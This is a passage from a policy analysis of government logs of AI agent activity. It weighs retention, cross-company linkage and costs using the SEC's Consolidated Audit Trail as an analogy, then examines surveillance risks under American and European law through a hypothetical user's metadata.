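Some harms take years to appear. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that continually finds and hires staff for a company, where its biases might show only after a long time. They conclude that logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running. A user can also replace one agent with another that has the same instructions and memory, so investigators may have to combine the logs of both.

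Companies often have reasons to keep much less than this. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some deployers offered business customers a service without logging, and that Google's version kept records for only 72 hours. The EU's six-month minimum is too short for harms that emerge slowly, and the American draft would let users delete their records. A right of access is useless once the records are gone, but a legislature could simply require companies to keep them longer.

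A longer retention period works only while the company exists. If Ruth's deployer goes bankrupt, it can't pay a fine for losing her records. A law could require a company to deposit its log with an archive when it closes, or to keep a copy with a custodian from the start. Someone would then have to pay for storage, perhaps for decades, and the state is the obvious last resort. This is a fairly good argument for a state archive, but the archive would need only the records of companies that had closed.

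### Linkage

Suppose Ruth's agent orders from Hillside through another company's price-comparison agent, and she receives 100 mg tablets instead of 50 mg. Her deployer's log shows a request for 50 mg, and Hillside's shows an order for 100 mg. Both are accurate, because the mistake happened at the company in the middle. An investigator with a right of access could trace the mistake with three requests, since each log records the next party. One search of a central log would be quicker, but the requests would work as long as the law could compel all three companies to comply.

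Companies' own logs would work in Ruth's case because she noticed the mistake. Chan and colleagues describe harms that might be invisible in any single log, such as agents that jointly keep prices high, or large numbers of agents that move money at the same time and overload a system. If nobody complains, officials don't know whose logs to ask for. A regulator that already holds the entries can look for suspicious patterns across companies. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, does something like this when it collects identifying information about traders above a certain threshold so that it can combine each trader's accounts at different brokers.

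Linkage is therefore the hardest of the five benefits to get without central collection. The regulator could instead send the same question to every deployer and add up the answers. That works for a known pattern, such as repeated orders of one drug, but it's poorly suited to finding one nobody has thought of. It also relies on each company to answer honestly. A private clearing house could combine the logs, but the law would have to require every company to join.

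Having the logs in one place doesn't link them, however. METR had trouble with the records of just one company, OpenAI. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the actions that had produced them. Some of the agents' communication had also gone through outside services that the main set of messages did not cover, though METR believes this was a small share. A log of many companies' agents would need common identifiers and synchronised clocks, which standards like those in the American bill could require.

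A regulator would also have to be able to read what it collected. Most of METR's transcripts were extremely long, so it had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they made errors that took some time to catch. METR estimates it used about $400,000 in free computing credits over the six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of that went on experiments. Entries as short as Ruth's would cost far less to search, and AI is quickly getting cheaper. But short entries would leave out the agents' reasoning, which METR used to work out why they had acted as they did. A regulator could use short entries to find a suspicious pattern, but would then have to ask the companies to explain it.

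## What happened when financial regulators built logs of automated trading?

The United States already has a central log of mostly automated actions across a whole industry. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) follows orders for shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives them until they trade or someone cancels them. The stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, own it jointly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires them to run it and supervises them. The CAT lets officials see activity across companies, which separate logs don't. But it took 14 years from proposal to completion and grew to about ten times its expected size, and in January 2026 the SEC approved removing every customer's name. In November the SEC proposed to take it over.

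### Scattered records and the flash crash

For several decades, American regulators investigated trading by sending brokers questionnaires, called blue sheets after the colour of the paper. In the late 1980s they moved to an electronic version, which they still use. Both versions give regulators access to trading data on request.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which asked for public comments in April as part of a review of the whole system, also describes partial logs. Two began as settlements of enforcement cases, in which the SEC made an association of securities dealers build a log for Nasdaq shares in 1996 and a group of options exchanges build one for options in 2000. Neither covered every market. To follow an order from one market to another, investigators had to convert the records to a common format and match them on whatever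 fields they shared. When records shared no useful fields, investigators had to link them by hand, if they could link them at all.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 made the problem hard to ignore. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and then recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes. The SEC and the derivatives regulator took nearly five months to publish their full account. The SEC proposed the CAT on 26 May, 20 days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It can hardly have designed so large a system in that time, so it probably already had the idea, and the crash gave it a persuasive example.

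The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the CAT fully implemented in July 2024. If a government proposed a log of agent activity today and took as long, it would finish in about 2040, when the agents would probably be very different. The CAT has replaced only some of the older systems. FINRA retired the Nasdaq log in 2021, but regulators still depend on blue sheets, and more so now that the CAT no longer includes customers' names.

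### How the trail rebuilds an order

Suppose Ruth asks her broker to buy 100 shares in a drug company. The broker sends the order to an exchange, where 60 shares trade, and Ruth then cancels the rest. With invented identifiers, the reports to the CAT would look roughly like this:

| Event | Who reports it | Order identifiers | Would a blue sheet show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker receives an order for 100 shares | Broker | A17 | No |
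| Broker routes the order to the exchange | Broker | A17, R52 | No |
| Exchange receives the order | Exchange | R52, X09 | No |
| 60 shares trade | Exchange | X09 | Yes |
| Ruth cancels the other 40 | Broker and exchange | A17, X09 | No |

The CAT's operator, a subsidiary of FINRA, links the reports that share an identifier. A17 connects Ruth's original order to the routing report, R52 connects the broker's report to the exchange's, and X09 connects the exchange's report to the trade. The operator then gives all the linked reports a single CAT-Order-ID. This is the plan's "daisy chain approach". It also works when a broker combines several customers' orders into one or splits an order between exchanges, although the chain then has branches.

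Because two companies report each handover, the design can reveal some missing entries, which a tree of hashes cannot do. If the exchange never reports receiving R52, the broker's routing report has no match, and the operator can tell that something is wrong. But if the broker ignores Ruth's order and never records it, no other company will have a report that reveals the omission.

Blue sheets contain only completed trades, so they are a poor way to catch some kinds of manipulation. In spoofing, a trader places orders that they intend to cancel, to make other people misjudge supply or demand, and then trades at the distorted price. Layering is a version that uses several orders at different prices. A blue sheet would show only an ordinary trade at a good price, but the CAT would also show the cancelled orders used to deceive people.

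A log of agent activity would have the same advantage over a shop's sales ledger. Hillside Pharmacy's ledger records what Ruth's agent bought, but not the orders it first placed and cancelled at five other pharmacies.

The operator links each order's records under a final CAT-Order-ID by 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the order, so a regulator gets Monday's orders in their final form the following Monday. This is fast enough for most investigations but much too slow to stop misconduct in progress, so a government that wanted to halt a group of misbehaving agents would need a different system.

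### What regulators have used it for

The SEC's December 2022 case SEC v. Billimek shows the value of searching across companies. The SEC charged a trader at a large asset manager with telling a day trader about the firm's big orders before they reached the market. The day trader bought or sold first, and the SEC put the profits at $47 million. The SEC credited CAT data with helping to uncover the scheme. The day trader's records would have looked like a lucky customer's, and the asset manager's like a normal fund's, so the pattern appears only when someone compares the two. Officials could have gotten the trades from blue sheets, but only if they already suspected these two people.

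It is harder to tell how much the CAT adds overall. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it forecast that the CAT would significantly improve surveillance, investigations and the reconstruction of market events. In April 2026, almost two years after the exchanges had finished building it, the SEC asked the public whether the CAT was necessary for regulators' work and whether something else should replace it. The request suggests that the benefits are less obvious than the costs, but it isn't an admission of failure, because regulators often ask such questions in a review. A count of the cases that could not have succeeded without the CAT would be better evidence than either the forecast or a single front-running case.

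### Ten times as many records

The 2016 plan projected 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, 10.5 times as many if the two counts use the same unit. Budgeted costs exceeded the forecast by a smaller factor. The SEC had expected the central system to cost $55.8 million a year. The exchanges first budgeted over $248 million for 2025, 4.4 times that amount, and then about $156 million for 2026, 2.8 times the forecast.

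| | Events | Annual cost | Cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 forecast | 14.6 trillion | $55.8 million | $3.82 |
| First 2025 budget, with 2024 events | 154 trillion | $248 million | $1.61 |
| 2026 budget, with 2024 events | 154 trillion | $156 million | $1.01 |

The lower two rows combine figures from different years, so the true unit costs are lower if trading has grown since 2024. Cloud computing fees can be compared more accurately because the SEC's cost-cutting order of 27 March, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), gives fees and events for the same years. The fees work out to $1.25 per million events in 2022, $1.10 in 2023 and $0.88 in 2024.

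The SEC greatly underestimated the volume of records but overestimated the price of handling each one. Automated quoting probably explains much of the volume. SEC staff calculated that the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, almost 28 times as many. Trading programs can update their quotes whenever other prices move, and each update is another message to log. The size of an agent log would likewise depend on how active the agents were rather than on how many people used them, so anyone who forecasts it from the number of users will probably underestimate it.

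An agent log could still be affordable. At the CAT's 2024 cloud price, processing and storing a billion agent actions a day would cost about $320,000 a year. The real cost would be higher because agents' entries may contain long texts and some costs don't shrink with volume. The CAT's operator alone accounted for $54 million of the last revised budget for 2025. These figures exclude what brokers spend on preparing and correcting their reports.

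Much of the saving since 2025 has come from storing data more cheaply and doing less with it. In December 2024 the SEC stopped requiring the operator to link the quotes of options market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. These quotes are among the most automated activity in the market, so the CAT became less thorough where it is most comparable to a log of AI agents. In December 2025 the exchanges proposed that the operator produce provisional links between orders only when the SEC asks for them, which an earlier exemption already allowed. The proposal was part of a package that the SEC approved, with modifications, in the March order. The exchanges estimated that the package would save $55 million to $73 million a year.

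They had considered a more drastic version that would have saved $70 million to $90 million, but industry groups warned that parts of it would raise brokers' compliance costs. Changes to a log can save its operator money by creating more work for the companies that report to it.

### Removing the names

The 2016 plan required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security or taxpayer numbers. The SEC wanted officials to quickly identify the person behind a suspicious order. The operator kept these details in a separate database, and the order records contained only a code for each customer.

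In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement for social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth, which left the name, address and birth year. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (13 January 2026) explains how the CAT can still recognise a customer without storing the social security number. Ruth's broker transforms her social security number into another value and sends only that value to a separate part of the CAT. The CAT transforms it again to produce her customer code, which the broker never sees. If Ruth opens an account with a second broker, her number produces the same code, so a regulator can see that one person placed orders through both.

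In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting names, addresses and birth years for individuals with a US social security or taxpayer number. The January 2026 order extended the exemption to everyone, including foreigners and companies, and required the CAT's owners to have the operator delete the details it already held. The exchanges expected the change to save $7 million to $9 million a year, but the SEC acted mainly to improve security. It concluded in 2025 that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get the names fairly efficiently another way.

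Critics also worried about how regulators would protect and use the data. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data had intensified calls to remove identifying information. Chris Iacovella, head of the trade group American Securities Association, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and said it was exposed to foreign hackers and to warrantless surveillance by the American government.

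The CAT now collects order records centrally, but officials have to ask brokers for customers' names. An official can follow Ruth's code through every order she places, at any broker, without knowing who she is. To identify her, the official looks up the account identifier that her broker assigned and asks the broker for her name. The official can also use a blue sheet to get her address, taxpayer number and employer.

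This protects Ruth much better from a hacker than from the SEC. Someone who steals the CAT's data gets codes instead of customers' names, but the SEC can identify any customer without a court order, by using its ordinary power to request brokers' records. Because the SEC has to ask the broker, a company outside the government knows about the request, and identifying thousands of people at once is laborious. A government could use the same design for AI agents and also require a court order before anyone connects a code to a name.

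Deleting the names was easy because the CAT stored them separately from the orders. In an append-only log, a deletion has to leave the hashes in place, or the old root hashes will no longer match. A legislature that might later change its mind about personal data would be wise to keep it out of the permanent entries from the start.

Some industry groups have questioned whether the CAT needs customer codes now that it has no names. The New York Stock Exchange argued that it does, because regulators would otherwise send brokers more blue sheet requests. The exchange has a good point. Without the codes, the CAT would show Ruth's orders at two brokers as if they came from two people, and would lose much of its value for finding suspicious patterns.

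In a section of its April release on civil liberties and privacy, the SEC also raised the possibility that staff with access might target someone out of personal, competitive or political animus. Competitive animus is a risk because exchange staff can search the data too, and exchanges compete with one another and with some of the brokers they regulate. If the SEC took over and restricted the exchanges' access, competitive misuse would be less likely, but fewer outsiders could observe any political misuse.

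### Lawsuits and the SEC's takeover

In Davidson v. Atkins, a proposed class action in Texas, investors argue that the SEC has no authority to require the CAT and that collecting everyone's orders is an unconstitutional search. In February 2026 the court granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until 15 July. The removal of names may weaken the investors' privacy argument, but if the SEC held the log itself, they could more easily argue that the government is doing the searching.

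The lawsuits over funding have had more effect. In July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the CAT's 2023 funding model. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. It also bars exchanges from creating a fee that passes their share directly to their members. The American Securities Association and others challenged the new model in the same court within days. Even if the model survives, it expires on 31 March 2028.

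The dispute is partly about who controls the CAT. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs it, and many exchanges belong to the same few companies. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. Brokers help pay for the system but have no vote, only seats on an advisory committee. If a government let a consortium of AI companies run an agent log, it could expect similar complaints, especially from small developers that pay for a system their larger competitors control.

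In August 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told the exchanges that he had asked his staff to draft a rule to end this arrangement. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) said that the SEC had received hundreds of comments, and that investors and market participants wanted it to take more responsibility for managing and funding the CAT. The SEC proposed the rule on 20 November. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data, but to the SEC or an organisation it designates, and Congress would pay. Atkins expected the transition to last until late 2027.

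The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment on the SEC's proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel among those who had already supported public funding. The securities industry's main trade group suggested the current operator could stay on under the SEC, while Nasdaq and Cboe wanted all exchanges to have equal access to the data. The proposal would also require companies to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and to check them before the market opens and during the day.

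Randall says the proposal would cut costs by more than $100 million a year. This figure probably includes savings the exchanges have already made, because a further cut of that size would leave only about $56 million of the 2026 budget to process the same data.

The takeover would change who decides what the CAT records and who pays for it. It would give the SEC little new information, since its staff can already search the log. The American Securities Association welcomed the plan, even though it had warned about government surveillance. Its members would no longer have to pay for the log, and the log no longer contains names. Congress would be able to shrink the log simply by cutting its budget, without voting on what it should record.

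### Identifying the program

The CAT's main identifiers are for orders, accounts and customers. European and Indian rules also require identifiers for the trading program. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, in force since 2018, an investment firm gives each algorithm a code. When the firm reports a trade to its national regulator, it must state which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which was responsible for executing it. High-frequency traders must also keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and hand it over on request. The EU collects completed trades centrally but leaves the fuller order records with the companies.

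India's markets regulator, SEBI, issued rules in February 2025 for ordinary investors who trade through algorithms. Orders from an algorithm must carry an identifier from the exchange so that officials can trace them. Investors who write their own programs must register them with the exchange through their broker if the programs send orders faster than a set rate. This threshold is a sensible way to avoid registering every hobbyist, and the American bill on AI agents could use a similar one for people who run an agent only for themselves.

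These codes would solve the problem that worried Singapore's central bank, that a bank's log cannot distinguish an agent from the customer whose password it uses. But they work best for programs that stay the same. A European firm assigns each code to a particular program or trading strategy. Ruth's agent might get a new model overnight, use something she mentioned last week, or follow an instruction it found on a pharmacy's website. Its identifier would show which agent acted, but much less about why its behavior changed. An agent log would probably also need to record the model version and the instructions.

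Trading is also much easier to log than agent activity. An order can be placed, routed, changed, cancelled or filled, and there isn't much else to record. Every broker and exchange describes these events in the same format and passes on the identifiers that link them. An agent might send an email, edit a contract or book an appointment by phone, and the person at the other end will not usually pass on an identifier. The CAT's reporters are also licensed companies that could lose their business if they refused to report, while many people who run agents need no licence.

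The entries would also be far more personal than trading records. An order for 100 shares reveals a little about Ruth's savings, but her agent's log would show that she takes sertraline, and perhaps whom she writes to and what she is planning. The SEC decided that keeping even each investor's name and address in a central log was no longer worth the risk.

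## Could a government use the log to watch its citizens?

A government that held readable entries from everyone's agents could learn a lot about almost anyone, even if the entries contained only metadata. American and European courts have limited several similar collections of data. Under their reasoning, a government could probably log a few high-risk uses of agents, but it would have trouble defending a log of everyone's shopping, appointments and messages.

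### A month of Ruth's metadata

Suppose the log keeps only metadata, without drug names, messages or instructions. Some of Ruth's entries for November 2026 might look like this:

| Date | Time | Counterparty | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 3 Nov | 09:14 | Hillside Pharmacy | $18.40 |
| Thu 5 Nov | 08:01 | Dr Lena Marsh, psychiatrist | $40.00 |
| Mon 9 Nov | 23:41 | Swift Payday Loans | $300.00 received |
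| Tue 10 Nov | 08:30 | Northgate Property Management | $1,150.00 |
| Thu 12 Nov | 08:01 | Dr Lena Marsh, psychiatrist | $40.00 |
| Sat 14 Nov | 10:30 | Northgate Tenants' Union | $10.00 |
| Sat 14 Nov | 10:32 | Daniel Reyes, through agent-2093 | None |
| Sat 14 Nov | 10:40 | Capital Coaches | $64.00 |
| Thu 19 Nov | 08:01 | Dr Lena Marsh, psychiatrist | $40.00 |
| Mon 23 Nov | 22:58 | Harper Employment Law | None |

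Ruth sees a psychiatrist on Thursdays and goes to a pharmacy, so she is probably taking psychiatric medication. If she pays the same $18.40 every month, the pharmacy's price list might reveal which drug. She took out a payday loan just before midnight on the 9th and paid her landlord the next morning, which suggests she couldn't otherwise cover the rent. The law firm suggests she has trouble at work, which her employer may not know about yet.

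The entries for 14 November reveal her politics and the identity of one of her friends. Her agent paid her dues to a tenants' union, contacted Daniel's agent and bought a coach ticket within ten minutes. If the union held a rally in the state capital that weekend, an official could guess where she was going. A central log would hold Daniel's entries too. If his agent bought a ticket from the same company at 10:41, the two are probably travelling together.

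Some of these guesses could be wrong. The psychiatrist might be treating Ruth's son, and Ruth might have borrowed the money for a friend. No one could tell from the metadata, and Ruth couldn't correct a wrong guess if she didn't know anyone had made it.

Officials could also ask for everyone who paid the tenants' union in November and get Ruth's name without having started with her. Police in Virginia did something similar with location records after a man robbed a credit union in 2019. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), they obtained a geofence warrant, which made Google search its records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data without names on 19 users. Police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of each person's movements, then chose three for Google to identify. One was Okello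 Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. The two-hour records showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital, mostly by people who had presumably just been near the credit union.

The government argued that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't reveal the reason for the visit. The Court answered that a few trips, such as to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer, can be private enough. The government's argument would be even weaker for an agent log, because Ruth's entry names the psychiatrist, while an investigator has to work out from location data which office a phone's owner visited.

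### The case against recording everyone

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, calls any law that makes companies keep metadata about all their users for the police "mass surveillance". EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* explains that such a law covers everyone, including people nobody suspects of anything. EDRi argues that metadata can be as sensitive as content, that large stores of it attract cyberattacks, and that freedom of expression and assembly depend on privacy. On this view, the log would harm Ruth if she decided not to join the tenants' union to avoid having the payment recorded.

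The log would also harm Ruth even if no official ever looked at her entries. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, point out that the EU's Court of Justice has always treated keeping data and accessing it as separate interferences with people's rights. Even an unread record lets a government look back at years of Ruth's life whenever it takes an interest in her, and a later government interested in different people would inherit the same record.

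Some opponents of agent identifiers think the identifiers could enable mass surveillance even without a log. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the information it has about its user. If an official body had to certify an agent as safe before giving it an identifier, the body would need to examine all three, including anything the user had told the agent about their health and relationships. These opponents also argue that safeguards designed for liberal democracies would do little for the many people who live under authoritarian governments. The opponents would require full identifiers only for business and government agents, and would let officials obtain a personal agent's details only with a court order.

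This argument is strongest against certifying each agent, which neither the American bill nor the Estonian plan clearly requires for personal agents. But even a simple identifier, like the customer codes in the Consolidated Audit Trail, would link Ruth's psychiatrist, loan and union dues, and her landlord could supply her name. An agent that used a new number for each transaction would be much harder to follow, but also harder to investigate.

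### How other agencies get the data

One agency's records can become useful to another. In the United States, people give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their addresses so that it can collect taxes. Section 6103 of the tax code keeps this information confidential but lets some federal officials use it to enforce non-tax criminal laws. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an agreement with the IRS to ask for 1.28 million taxpayer records in the summer of 2025.

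The law requires an agency that wants a taxpayer's address to first give the IRS the person's name and address. This limits the exception to people the agency has already identified, so that nobody can use tax records as a general directory. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Access to IRS Taxpayer Info Blocked in Federal Court* reports that, according to the plaintiffs' motion, the IRS began sharing information on thousands of taxpayers on 4 August 2025. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the sharing after finding that the exchange procedure didn't require ICE to supply the addresses.

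On 24 February 2026, in a separate challenge, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to halt the agreement itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. But *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the order blocking the IRS's policy on 8 September. FedScoop reports that the judges put the IRS "on notice twice over" about the previous summer's disclosures and warned of civil and criminal penalties for anyone who wilfully broke the law.

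The plaintiffs won because Congress had written an exact condition into the statute. A vaguer rule, such as one that allowed sharing "where necessary for law enforcement", would have given them a much weaker case. Even so, the appeals court ruled 13 months after the sharing began, and a ruling can't undo what ICE has already learned. An agent log would be more tempting to agencies than tax records because it would show recent activity, such as where Ruth's parcels went last week.

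In France, the use of telecoms metadata spread with the approval of the national courts. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice allowed governments to make telecoms companies keep everyone's metadata during a genuine threat to national security. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, cite research that France has turned this exception into the rule, with prosecutors affirming such a threat continuously since 1994. French investigators also appear to be able to "freeze" some of this data and use it in serious crime cases. France's approach may be unlawful, because the EU's court allows reuse only for the original purpose or a more important one. However, France's two highest courts for such matters accepted its use of the security exception.

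Internet providers in France must keep data that the state also uses to identify people who share copyrighted films and music. The agency responsible sends two warnings before it resorts to legal action. A government could make similar use of a log created to catch dangerous AI agents, for example to find people with unpaid parking fines.

### American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. When a company holds the evidence, the dispute is usually over whether obtaining it counts as a search. Four Supreme Court decisions are relevant to agent logs, and they support different conclusions.

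*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) supports a narrow log. Congress had required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain thresholds. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the Court upheld the law partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and had a clear connection to law enforcement. The government also needed legal process to obtain the records. A law that made deployers record, say, an agent's orders of dangerous chemicals would be much like this one, but a central log that received every entry from every agent would lack most of these features.

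*United States v. Miller* (1976) helps the government much more. The Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. The Court extended this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Under the doctrine, Ruth takes the risk that her deployer and pharmacy will pass her order to the government, so neither disclosure is a search of Ruth.

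The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers. It also reasoned that people don't really share these records voluntarily, since modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

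De Mello Barreto applied this reasoning to AI services in 2025. He thought conversations with AI were at least as revealing as location data, but that it was harder to claim people shared them involuntarily, because they choose to type their questions. That objection is weaker for agents, since Ruth gave hers only one instruction and it now produces a new record every month without her doing anything.

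*Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three, strengthened the case for protecting agent logs. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The Court rejected both arguments. It said that even short periods can be revealing, and that a time limit means little when officials can choose any two hours from a database covering everything. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that the majority compared location records to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that people store with companies. An agent's log would often resemble a calendar more than a deposit slip. The Court also refused to decide the matter "app-by-app, feature-by-feature".

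The Court did not overrule *Miller*, though, and a log that contained only payments would look a lot like bank records. State courts also disagree about searches that start with an activity and identify the people who did it. Paul, Weiss cites a 2023 Colorado decision that police need a warrant to find out who searched for particular words, and a 2025 Pennsylvania decision that they don't. A request for the names of everyone whose agent paid the tenants' union would raise the same question.

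A warrant requirement might also protect people less than it seems to. The Supreme Court left open whether the geofence warrant was valid. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will not benefit from his victory, because courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. People whom officials watch but never charge also have no trial at which to challenge the evidence.

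In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police went to a company for records about particular people or places. If the government ran the log, it would already have the records, so the main constitutional question would be whether it could compel companies to send them. The investors suing over the Consolidated Audit Trail have raised that question about trading data. The Court's worry in *Chatrie* about a database in which officials can look up anyone's past would seem to apply more strongly when officials own the database.

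### European law

European judges have repeatedly rejected laws that order companies to keep records of everyone's communications. A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to keep data on the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication, and the location of mobile phones. They had to keep it for six months to two years, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. The Court of Justice struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* on 8 April 2014. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that national laws could not require such retention either, and that a court or independent authority must review police requests for retained data in advance. In 2022, it rejected general retention even for periods of four and ten weeks.

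The Court has allowed more since 2020, depending on why a government wants the data and how much the data reveals. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention during a serious threat to national security, and retention targeted by criteria such as group or area to fight serious crime. It also allowed companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for use against serious crime. In a second *La Quadrature* judgment, in 2024, it extended this to ordinary offences such as illegal file-sharing, provided that a "watertight" separation prevents officials from combining the addresses with other data to build a picture of someone's life.

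These judgments concern telecoms companies, but the rights behind them apply more widely. In November 2022 the Court struck down an EU rule that let anyone look up who ultimately owned a company. It found that public access seriously interfered with the owners' privacy and that the fight against money laundering didn't justify it. The Court did accept that journalists and campaign groups could have a legitimate interest in the information. A public log of Ruth's purchases would be far harder to defend than a public list of company owners.

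The law may soon become more permissive. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his view that governments could require general retention if technical barriers kept the categories of data apart for the whole retention period. He still considered the Belgian law in the case unlawful because it required no real separation and let companies decide some of what they kept. His opinion isn't binding, and the judges haven't ruled yet. Berthélémy and Lund urge them to reject it, arguing that it would simplify the law by lowering the standard of privacy.

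The European Commission has been considering a new retention law. It had planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by mid-year. In July the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reported that the Commission had not published the results and that reservations in at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain.

If the Court applied its current approach to an agent log, the log would probably have to meet these conditions:

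| Condition | What it would mean for an agent log |
|---|---|
| Serious purpose | The law names the serious harms that justify the log |
| Targeted collection | Objective criteria determine which agents or actions it covers; covering everyone requires a real and current threat to national security |
| Limited retention | The operator deletes entries once they are no longer strictly necessary |
| Independent approval | A court or independent body approves access before an official reads sensitive entries |
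| Restricted reuse | Officials use entries only for the original purpose or a more important one |
| Separation | If the log covers everyone, officials can't combine entries to profile a person |
| Limits on automated searches | Computers may scan everyone's entries only for national security, with fixed criteria and human review of each match |

A six-month retention limit might not hinder investigators much. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite figures from 2011 in which about 90 percent of the communications data that police requested was no more than six months old. Investigating harms that emerge slowly, such as a hiring agent's bias, would require a longer retention period, which would need a separate justification.

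The last two conditions are a bigger problem for supporters of a central log. The main advantage of such a log is that a regulator could find unreported patterns across companies, but this would require combining entries and scanning them automatically. European law treats both as especially serious when the records cover everyone. A government could look for price-fixing among companies' purchasing agents without including Ruth's agent, but the law gives officials less freedom to search a log that covers more people.

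### What people do when they think someone is watching

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful behaviour because they fear surveillance. The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. He compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became public. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, and an upward trend turned downward.

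The timing fits a chilling effect on lawful reading of encyclopaedia articles about terrorism. But page views don't show who stopped reading, or why. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and 48 articles are a small sample. Penney studied a sudden scandal about secret surveillance, whereas people might get used to a log that the government had announced in advance. But Ruth would have more to fear from an entry about her psychiatrist than from one about an article she had read. The study supports the claim that publicity about surveillance changes what some people do, but it can't show how many would stop using agents for private matters.

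Evidence that retention helps the police is also thin. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that a 2020 study for the Commission found that police could not provide reliable figures on how often retained data had been decisive. They also describe a 2026 study of 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019, which found that crime rates fell significantly, but only at least a year after governments introduced data retention. The reduction seemed to come from deterrence rather than more arrests. A lot else changed in those countries over 20 years, so the study isn't conclusive.

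If the deterrence result is right, though, it makes the chilling effect more plausible. The same phone records that lead one person to give up a fraud can lead another not to call a psychiatrist. A government can't easily argue that a log would deter criminals without affecting anyone else. People who wanted privacy could also go back to shopping in person or run an agent on their own computer, which would make the log less complete.

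### A log of high-risk uses only

Supporters of logging can fairly reply that most of these objections apply to a log that covers everyone. A regulator could record what a bank's lending agent does, or one that controls power station equipment, without recording a private citizen's shopping. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. Such a log would mainly be a check on powerful organisations, although a lending agent's records would contain details about loan applicants.

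De Mello Barreto proposes a narrow scheme for catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Software would look only for predefined signs of such misuse, and companies could not send unflagged conversations in bulk. Officials could not use what they received for any lesser purpose. An independent board would watch for expansion of the scheme, the law would require deletion after a set time unless a warrant preserved the data, and people could sue over improper access. The right to sue matters because the IRS case depended on outsiders who were willing and able to go to court.

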